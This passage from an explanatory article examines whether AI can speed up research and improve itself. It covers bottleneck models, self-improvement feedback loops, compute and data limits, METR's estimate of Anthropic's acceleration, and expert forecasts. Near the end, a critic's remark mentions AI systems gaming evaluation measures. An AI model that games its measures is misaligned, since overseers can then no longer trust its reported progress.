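| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 8.9 | 18 | 79 |

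The 225-fold figure depends on every instrument becoming infinitely good. If half the machine tasks stay as they are, automating 90% of the human tasks speeds up progress at most 18-fold. Equipment then accounts for most of the remaining cost, so automating the last 10% of human tasks would raise the limit only to 36-fold.

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, which is also Amodei's guess for biology. With θ at −1, AI must take over at least 53% of the human tasks to achieve this, even if all machines are infinitely good. If AI takes over 60%, the machines need to be roughly 100 times better than today's, and if it takes over 80%, only about ten times better. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, AI has to take over at least 78% of the human tasks. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does them. Amodei's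 forecast is consistent with this, because he imagines AI as a virtual biologist that runs whole projects and directs robots and people in the laboratory, although the people it directs are still doing human tasks.

The model makes some generous assumptions. When AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, all the researchers move to the remaining 10%. Jones assumes for simplicity that they are equally good at every task, but a statistician may make a poor laboratory technician. He also assumes that wages stay the same however many people the laboratory hires. This is reasonable for one laboratory, but if every laboratory wanted 50% more technicians, their pay would rise.

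All these figures describe the initial speed-up, which shrinks over time if each advance makes the next one harder. Jones adds that bottlenecks apply a second time when the economy combines the results of many fields, because the fields that advance slowly hold back the total. But even a modest speed-up would matter greatly. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, an increase of 44%, living standards after 150 years would be about 47 times today's instead of 15 times.

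### What team citations reveal about bottlenecks

Jones's choice of θ = −1 comes mainly from a study of scientific teams. In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) scored each scientist or inventor based on citations to their work, then looked for the kind of average of members' scores that best predicted citations to the team's papers and patents. The estimates of θ were below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied, and the typical field was close to the harmonic mean (θ = −1). This average gives more weight to lower scores, so a weaker colleague lowers the team's impact more than a stronger one raises it. For example, if one member of a pair scores 10 and the other 90, the harmonic mean is 18, while the ordinary average is 50.

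The study's comparison of researchers with higher and lower scores is good evidence about teams of people, but Jones applies it to the question of what happens when AI makes analysis abundant and the number of microscopes stays the same. The right value of θ for that question could be lower, because analysis can't replace a missing measurement, or higher, because good analysis can show which measurements are unnecessary.

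Jones has other reasons to expect strong bottlenecks. In many projects one serious mistake, such as a faulty seal on a rocket, ruins everything, which implies that θ is no higher than zero. He also notes that his computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. This shows that fast calculation alone is not enough, but θ need not be as low as −1 to explain it. Even if θ were zero, and calculation made up 5% of the work, making calculation ten billion times better would speed up progress only 3.2-fold.

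The experiments Jones proposes would give a better estimate. Researchers would list the tasks in one field, compare AI with people on each task, and vary how much of each task gets done to see how the result changes. Part of this already exists for machine learning. PaperBench, a test from 2025, divides the replication of 20 research papers into 8,316 separately graded pieces. The best AI system at the time completed 21% of the work. That figure is too old to describe current models, but the method could be repeated in biology or chemistry, where the result is likely to be very different.

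### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply the same formula to the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people or AI could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as building and transport. In education, for example, AI could write better teaching materials, but a teacher would still have to use them with a class.

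If the outputs of the two sectors are complements (θ below zero) and physical output stays fixed, adding AI raises total output towards a ceiling. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. If the outputs are substitutes (θ above zero), total output has no ceiling, because AI can replace more and more of what the physical sector provides. Kording and Marinescu argue that economists who expect modest effects from AI assume complements, while AI researchers who expect explosive growth assume substitutes.

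Their main scenario uses an elasticity of 0.6, so θ is −0.67, and gives the physical sector a weight of 0.2. If both sectors start with the same output, the formula puts the ceiling at about 11 times the starting level. They also test values of θ from −1 to −0.1. With the same weight, the ceiling is 5 times the starting level when θ is −1 and almost 10 million times when θ is −0.1. Returns to intelligence saturate in both cases, but the higher ceiling would have no practical importance.

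Neither number in the main scenario comes from measuring how AI and physical work combine. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that no direct measurement of θ exists. They took the elasticity from estimates of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with capital such as machines and buildings, reasoning that capital resembles the physical sector and labour resembles intelligence. The comparison is loose, since a worker on an assembly line does physical work as well as using judgement. Kording and Marinescu chose the weight of 0.2 to illustrate a possible pattern in wages. With a weight of 0.1 the ceiling would be 32 times the starting level, and with 0.35 it would be about 5 times.

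They offer some historical evidence for saturation. The price of computing has halved roughly every two years for decades, yet information technology added at most one percentage point to annual US growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. This is fair evidence that making one input very cheap doesn't transform an economy by itself. It is weaker evidence about AI, because earlier computers could do only a small part of the work in the intelligence sector.

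Their evidence from human intelligence is weaker still. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140. Most did well, but not all were outstandingly successful, and two future Nobel laureates had scored too low on his tests to be included. These results may reflect the limits of childhood IQ tests more than the value of intelligence.

### Robots and redesigned work

Kording and Marinescu's simulations of rapid AI growth hold the stock of physical capital fixed. They justify this by noting that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, whereas the total capital used by American businesses grew by only 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. This difference makes the assumption reasonable over a few years, but over several decades the ceiling on output would rise. If the whole physical sector grew by 3.4% a year, the ceiling would double about every 21 years.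 Saturation would then limit how fast output could grow, but not the level it could eventually reach.

Robots could raise the ceiling faster by making physical labour much easier to replace. Kording and Marinescu accept this possibility, but they expect the change to be slow because robot prices fall much more slowly than computing prices. After adjusting for inflation, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a fall of about 5% a year.

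The price of a robot is an incomplete measure, however. A robot arm that can only repeat one weld may have nearly the same motors and joints as one that can pack any box, and the difference is mostly software. Better AI could therefore make existing kinds of robot useful for many more jobs, even if their price stopped falling. People would still have to build the robots in large numbers, at least until robots could do that too. Factories, mines and power stations would then set the pace of growth in the physical sector. That growth could be much faster than 3.4% a year but would still be far slower than software's.

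People can also change the list of tasks, which both models treat as given. Intelligence products have already replaced some physical ones, as when streaming replaced pressing and shipping music discs and video calls replaced some business flights. Kording and Marinescu note that changes like these would raise θ over time. In research, an AI that halved the number of experiments needed for each advance would double the limits in Jones's model, raising his 2.25-fold limit, for example, to 4.5-fold.

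Genewein and colleagues add that if AI makes most mental work cheap, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and therefore the most valuable ones to automate. The share of automated tasks is then unlikely to stay fixed for long, although a strong incentive to automate a task doesn't make it possible.

For these reasons, both models are more useful for the next few years than for the distant future. They give good reason to doubt that better reasoning alone will speed up physical research more than a few times over while laboratories, factories and rules stay as they are. The limits they predict become much less reliable once AI has had time to change the equipment and the methods.

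### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips, which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by 6.8% a year.

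They found similar declines almost everywhere they looked. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Tom Relihan of the MIT Sloan School of Management reports that they concluded the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

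These findings also support an optimistic view of AI, although sceptics often cite them as evidence of diminishing returns to greater intelligence. Doubling every 13 years is very slow compared with AI's growth. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate it would grow 18-fold in under two years. If agents could fully replace researchers, their numbers could easily outpace the decline for as long as such growth lasted.

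Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, so their measure includes laboratories and equipment, which agents can't yet replace. An 18-fold increase in agents would not increase research effort 18-fold, because the chip industry would also need more clean rooms and test equipment.

Whether progress has become "harder" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did. Each researcher has become more than a million times as productive if output is counted in transistors added. Bloom and colleagues have a good reason to count doublings instead, since economic growth is also a percentage, but their result doesn't mean that today's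 researchers achieve less in absolute terms.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge, using the patents of all American firms over 45 years. On average, the number of patents for a given amount of research has risen. Firms whose patents grow faster also see faster productivity growth, and this link has stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, because a firm can divide one invention among several patents, but the steady link with productivity suggests that patents have not just become more trivial.

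*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, describes what each explanation implies for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs. If Fort and colleagues are right, much of the slowdown has other causes, and more inventions would do less to reverse it.

Machines also won't necessarily face the same declining returns as human researchers. The Korea Times cites a 1975 remark by the physicist Paul Dirac that second-rate physicists had found it easy to do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, while first-rate physicists now struggled to do second-rate work. Mathematicians might have said the same about their oldest problems before 2026, when AI systems solved several of them within months. In fields that depend almost entirely on thinking, people had reached their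 own limits, but better reasoners could still make rapid progress.

### What the Manhattan Project spent on thinking

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States almost $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the bombs, at $74 million, or about 4% of the total. Research elsewhere took another 4%. Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) points out that about 80% was spent on the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Wellerstein quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, telling Congress in 1945 that the scientists had been essential but could never have produced the bomb without industry.

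In Jones's model with θ at −1, the Manhattan Project would have gone only about 18% faster if its research, which took 8% of the spending, had been instant and free. The Korea Times uses the same costs to argue, correctly, that a data centre full of geniuses would still need factories. That need explains why scientific knowledge alone did not bring Germany close to a bomb.

But the share of money spent on research is a poor measure of what better research would have been worth. The United States spent about $1 billion on three kinds of uranium enrichment plant and another $390 million on plutonium production, partly because nobody knew in advance which method would work. It also spent $27 million on backup heavy-water plants that it hardly used. Better predictions could have saved more than the cost of Los Alamos. Engineers later learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which need about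 a fiftieth of the electricity used by gaseous diffusion, the method of the most expensive wartime plant.

The physicists also found a way to get more out of the uranium they already had. After the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium meant for one bomb to make several bombs of the more efficient design that the test had just proved. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because reworking the metal would have taken time.

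## Whether AI can remove its own limits

Jones, Kording and Marinescu ask what happens when reasoning becomes plentiful and other inputs stay scarce. But AI can also help produce the scarce inputs and build better AI. If every improvement makes the next one easier, the limits in their models could keep rising.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build its successor. In the chip loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. In the production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, data centres and power stations.

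Ord gives three examples of how long one round can take: seconds to redesign a model's scaffold (the instructions and tools around it), months to improve pretraining, and decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's finest circuits. The table adds rough estimates for the other steps.

| Loop | Shortest plausible feedback time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to days for small changes, weeks to months for a new model | Experiments and training runs |
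| Chips | About a year for a new design, decades for a new way of printing circuits | Testing, and the three months or so that a wafer spends in the factory |
| Production | About four months for a data centre, two years or more for a chip factory | Construction, machinery and power connections |

The four-month figure comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in 2024 turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. xAI already had the building, and other companies had made the chips, so a full round of the production loop would take much longer. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive also says hardware cycle times are "much longer" than those in AI research.

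These times reflect present methods, not laws of physics. An *E. coli* bacterium can copy all its own machinery in 20 minutes, but nobody knows how to make a chip factory do anything similar.

The quickest rounds of self-improvement probably achieve little by themselves. Ord argues that an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will soon run out of improvements if its underlying model never changes. Self-improvement through software alone still gets most of the attention because it needs no new hardware, so if it worked, AI could improve enormously before another data centre was built.

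### What the growth equation predicts

A common model of such a loop is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the AI's capability, k a constant that sets the initial speed, and r a measure of how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. The table shows how many years A takes to grow if it starts at 1 and k is 1.

| r | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
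| 0 | 9 | 99 | 999 | Never |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 | Never |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | Never |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |

When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

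For the software loop, r comes from the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, in which λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, effort equals compute multiplied by the software's efficiency, A. The exponent of A is then 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and progress accelerates if the larger workforce more than makes up for new ideas being harder to find.

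Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

### Why infinity needs vanishing feedback times

According to Ord, the equation makes infinite growth seem too easy to reach, partly because it assumes that the speed of progress is a power of A. If dA/dt equals A log A instead, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another.

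The larger problem is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to finish one AI before it can help build the next. If each round of development takes six months, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

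Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold. The feedback times, which he calls generation times, must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the gains must add up without limit. Rounds lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on all fit into one year, but rounds lasting one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on eventually exceed any fixed period. If the times shrink fast enough, adding the same amount of capability each round is enough.

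Ray Solomonoff, whose theory lies behind AIXI, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over making computers faster and runs on the computers it improves. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after takes six months, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five. Their speed then keeps growing 16-fold a year, which is finite but still faster than anything in the history of computing.

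Ord thinks feedback times very likely have a minimum. He describes three phases that could follow today's exponential growth. First, AI takes over more of the research and feedback times fall, so the growth rate rises. Then feedback times reach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by about the same proportion, which Ord finds plausible but can't demonstrate.

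Early measurements can't show for certain which path AI is on. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. Capability would never reach infinity under this pattern, but its early growth would look like growth that does. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their feedback times, since these affect the outcome more than the size of each gain.

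He also warns that research could become dangerously fast without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Where growth could stop

Ord's full list of ceilings has six entries:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would not know everything or be able to do everything.
- Resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and spreading beyond it would be slow.
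- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make poor use of its compute compared with some other design.
- Training data. Existing data say little about skills that people can't put into words or that depend on a particular setting.
- The starting point. The AI that begins the process may have faults that stop progress before any of the other ceilings.

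An intelligence explosion would end at the lowest ceiling that AI could not raise. Writers often assume instead that it would end near the first of these ceilings, and then picture an all-knowing machine. The actual end point could still be high, since even the most cautious estimate was that software could improve by a factor of 100.

### Can more researchers make up for missing chips?

The usual objection to the software loop is that machine learning is an experimental science. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. As ideas got harder to find, each discovery would also need more experiments.

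Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, quantified this objection in a November 2026 interview. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports his view that chips, not people, limited OpenAI's progress even in 2024. He rejects the argument that automating 90% of AI research would make it ten times as fast, and 99% a hundred times as fast. He estimates that companies use their chips about 35% as well as they could for making discoveries, and that full automation might raise this to 90%, a one-time gain as large as the step from GPT-4o to o3.

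That would yield 2.6 times as much discovery from the same chips, and going on to 99% would add only another 10%. McGrew expects progress to slow after that until somebody builds more hardware. This conclusion follows from his scale, which measures how well a company uses its chips as a percentage of the best possible use and so cannot exceed 100%. But the best possible use may improve. If a new method let researchers learn from a small experiment what used to take a large one, the same chips could yield many more discoveries.

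In the longer term, McGrew expects machines to design and build new factories, including data centres, without millions of workers. He therefore rejects an explosion based on software alone but accepts something close to the production loop.

Economists express the same objection with the constant-elasticity formula, using AI labour and compute as the two inputs. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates how much faster software could improve if AI labour grew without limit and compute stayed fixed. The table extends his calculation to smaller increases in labour and keeps his equal weighting of the two inputs.

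| θ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI had argued that the last row was a reasonable guide, because a study of American manufacturing found that manufacturers could substitute workers for capital to about that degree. If so, software progress could never become six times as fast as today without more chips.

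In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution in AI research itself. They collected estimates of staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought much more computing per researcher, which implied an elasticity of about 2.6. If that is right, researchers can replace computing fairly easily and there is no ceiling.

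Their second estimate counted the experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments took more computing power as models grew, but the companies barely changed the number of experiments per researcher. The resulting elasticity was about zero, meaning extra researchers without extra chips would achieve nothing. Data from only four companies can't show which estimate is better, and that depends mainly on whether progress requires experiments at full scale.

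Davidson argues that limited compute for experiments doesn't stop algorithms from improving. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so that supply could support fewer and fewer experiments at that scale, yet algorithms kept improving. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more small experiments on the same chips. However, his later work accepts that some methods show their value only in large training runs.

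He gives several other reasons to distrust figures from manufacturing. They usually cover only the first year or so after a change, and businesses get more out of extra workers once they have had time to reorganise. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies varied only about twofold, whereas the software loop could multiply AI labour by thousands. The studies also measured the effect of having more workers rather than smarter ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

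A reader's comment below the essay gives an example that counts against low values of θ. Because the formula treats its two inputs alike, a company whose only computer was a man with an abacus could have concluded that modern chips would speed up its research only about fourfold.

Davidson's best guess is that θ lies between −0.2 and 0. He says values in this range make little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This slightly understates their effect, since the table already shows a threefold gap at 1,000 times the labour. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year.

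The result also depends on the equal weights. If compute made up two-thirds of research spending and θ were 0, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 10 times as fast instead of 32. In the growth equation, λ would be multiplied by one third, so the loop would accelerate only if λ were more than three times β. A shortage of compute could therefore stop the loop from sustaining itself even without a hard ceiling.

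### Data that nobody has collected

AI systems that do AI research might also lack data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026), Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI development depends on many skills that people learn only on the job. Examples include coordinating dozens of research projects, running computer clusters the size of small cities and making the chips inside them. Much of this knowledge exists only in the heads of the people who do the work, and some depends on studies nobody has run.

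Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. He suspects that training an AI would need months of these recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would need more time to learn to use such data. Such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

Peter McIntyre says his company, Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI developers, already has trouble finding experts. Teaching models to resist hidden instructions planted by attackers requires people who are very good at such attacks, and there are few to hire. He warns that building environments too quickly would only produce "slop".

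Davidson disagrees in *Data Bottlenecks Won't Stop an Intelligence Explosion*, and Transformer describes some of his reasoning. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that learning can take far less data than AI uses now. An AI that found an equally efficient way to learn could practise in software, then use a small amount of real-world data to check that the method works outside software. Companies also have a strong incentive to pay for whatever data they lack, and already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers.

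A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after more than 15 years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive, so comparing those hours with AI's training data understates how much data people need. The example still shows that learning doesn't inherently require the enormous amounts of data AI uses today. But learning more efficiently doesn't make slow results arrive sooner. If 1,000 copies of an AI each spent a month at a different company and shared what they learned, they would collect about 83 years of experience, but they still wouldn't know how their decisions would turn out five years later.

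In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) offers some evidence that AI could improve its own data. He describes a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which takes expertise in machine learning rather than in law or medicine.

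An AI that could do machine-learning research could probably continue that work. But the study covers only pretraining and provides little evidence about the environments McIntyre builds or the factory skills Reed has in mind. A lack of data is therefore more likely to delay AI in physical and specialised jobs than to stop it from improving at programming and mathematics.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

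In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Most of this debate relies on models and analogies, but METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

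METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's progress to accelerate. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by working independently.

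That was more than many well-informed people had expected. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

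The estimate warrants caution because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Taken alone, the scores of Anthropic's public models could reflect a single jump with the release of Mythos, and only the scores of its unreleased models clearly indicate a lasting acceleration. Nobody outside the company can check the rest of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving other developers a plan for going faster.

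Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers of this kind are hard to get.

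A 12-fold speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller speedup overall. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.7 times as fast.

Counts of code and agent activity have a similar weakness. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. It was also running a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but extra compute may explain part of that. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a reader considered a case where researchers spend half their time on code and the other half on work that code can't replace. Even if writing code took no time, they could only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. If a company writes far more than twice as much code, either AI is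 also helping with the other work or much of the extra code adds little.

The report also gives some idea of Anthropic's feedback times. The company finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so new models arrived one to two months apart. Their development may have overlapped, so each model didn't necessarily help build the next. Even so, intervals this short leave time for several rounds of the software loop in a year.

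METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

### Forecasts from the same evidence

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each unit of improvement leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 units more. An initial gain of one unit would then grow to between 1.11 and 1.25 units before the effect died out. Naam still expects very rapid progress, driven by growing resources, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

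His September essay argued, among other things, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's findings, published about six weeks later, greatly weaken that argument. They don't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because AI can double the pace of research while progress still depends on a growing supply of chips and money.

Dwarkesh Patel used to be closer to Naam's position. He suspected that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field, according to Transformer, and earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In a 13 November essay, he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly only months, from matching the best human AI researchers (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030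 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*).

Patel reasons that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI advanced quickly, because computers can check many of the results in both fields. For example, researchers can measure a model's loss on unseen text, how fast it masters a new video game or how many open problems it solves. He accepts that current systems are narrow, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce much more general systems.

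Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work is defining measures that an AI can't game. Patel replied that good general measures already exist. The history of reasoning models supports both views. Pretraining loss is hard to game, but an AI that optimised only that loss would have missed the advance from GPT-4o to o3.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

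Both men think their probabilities do not differ much, and that either is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
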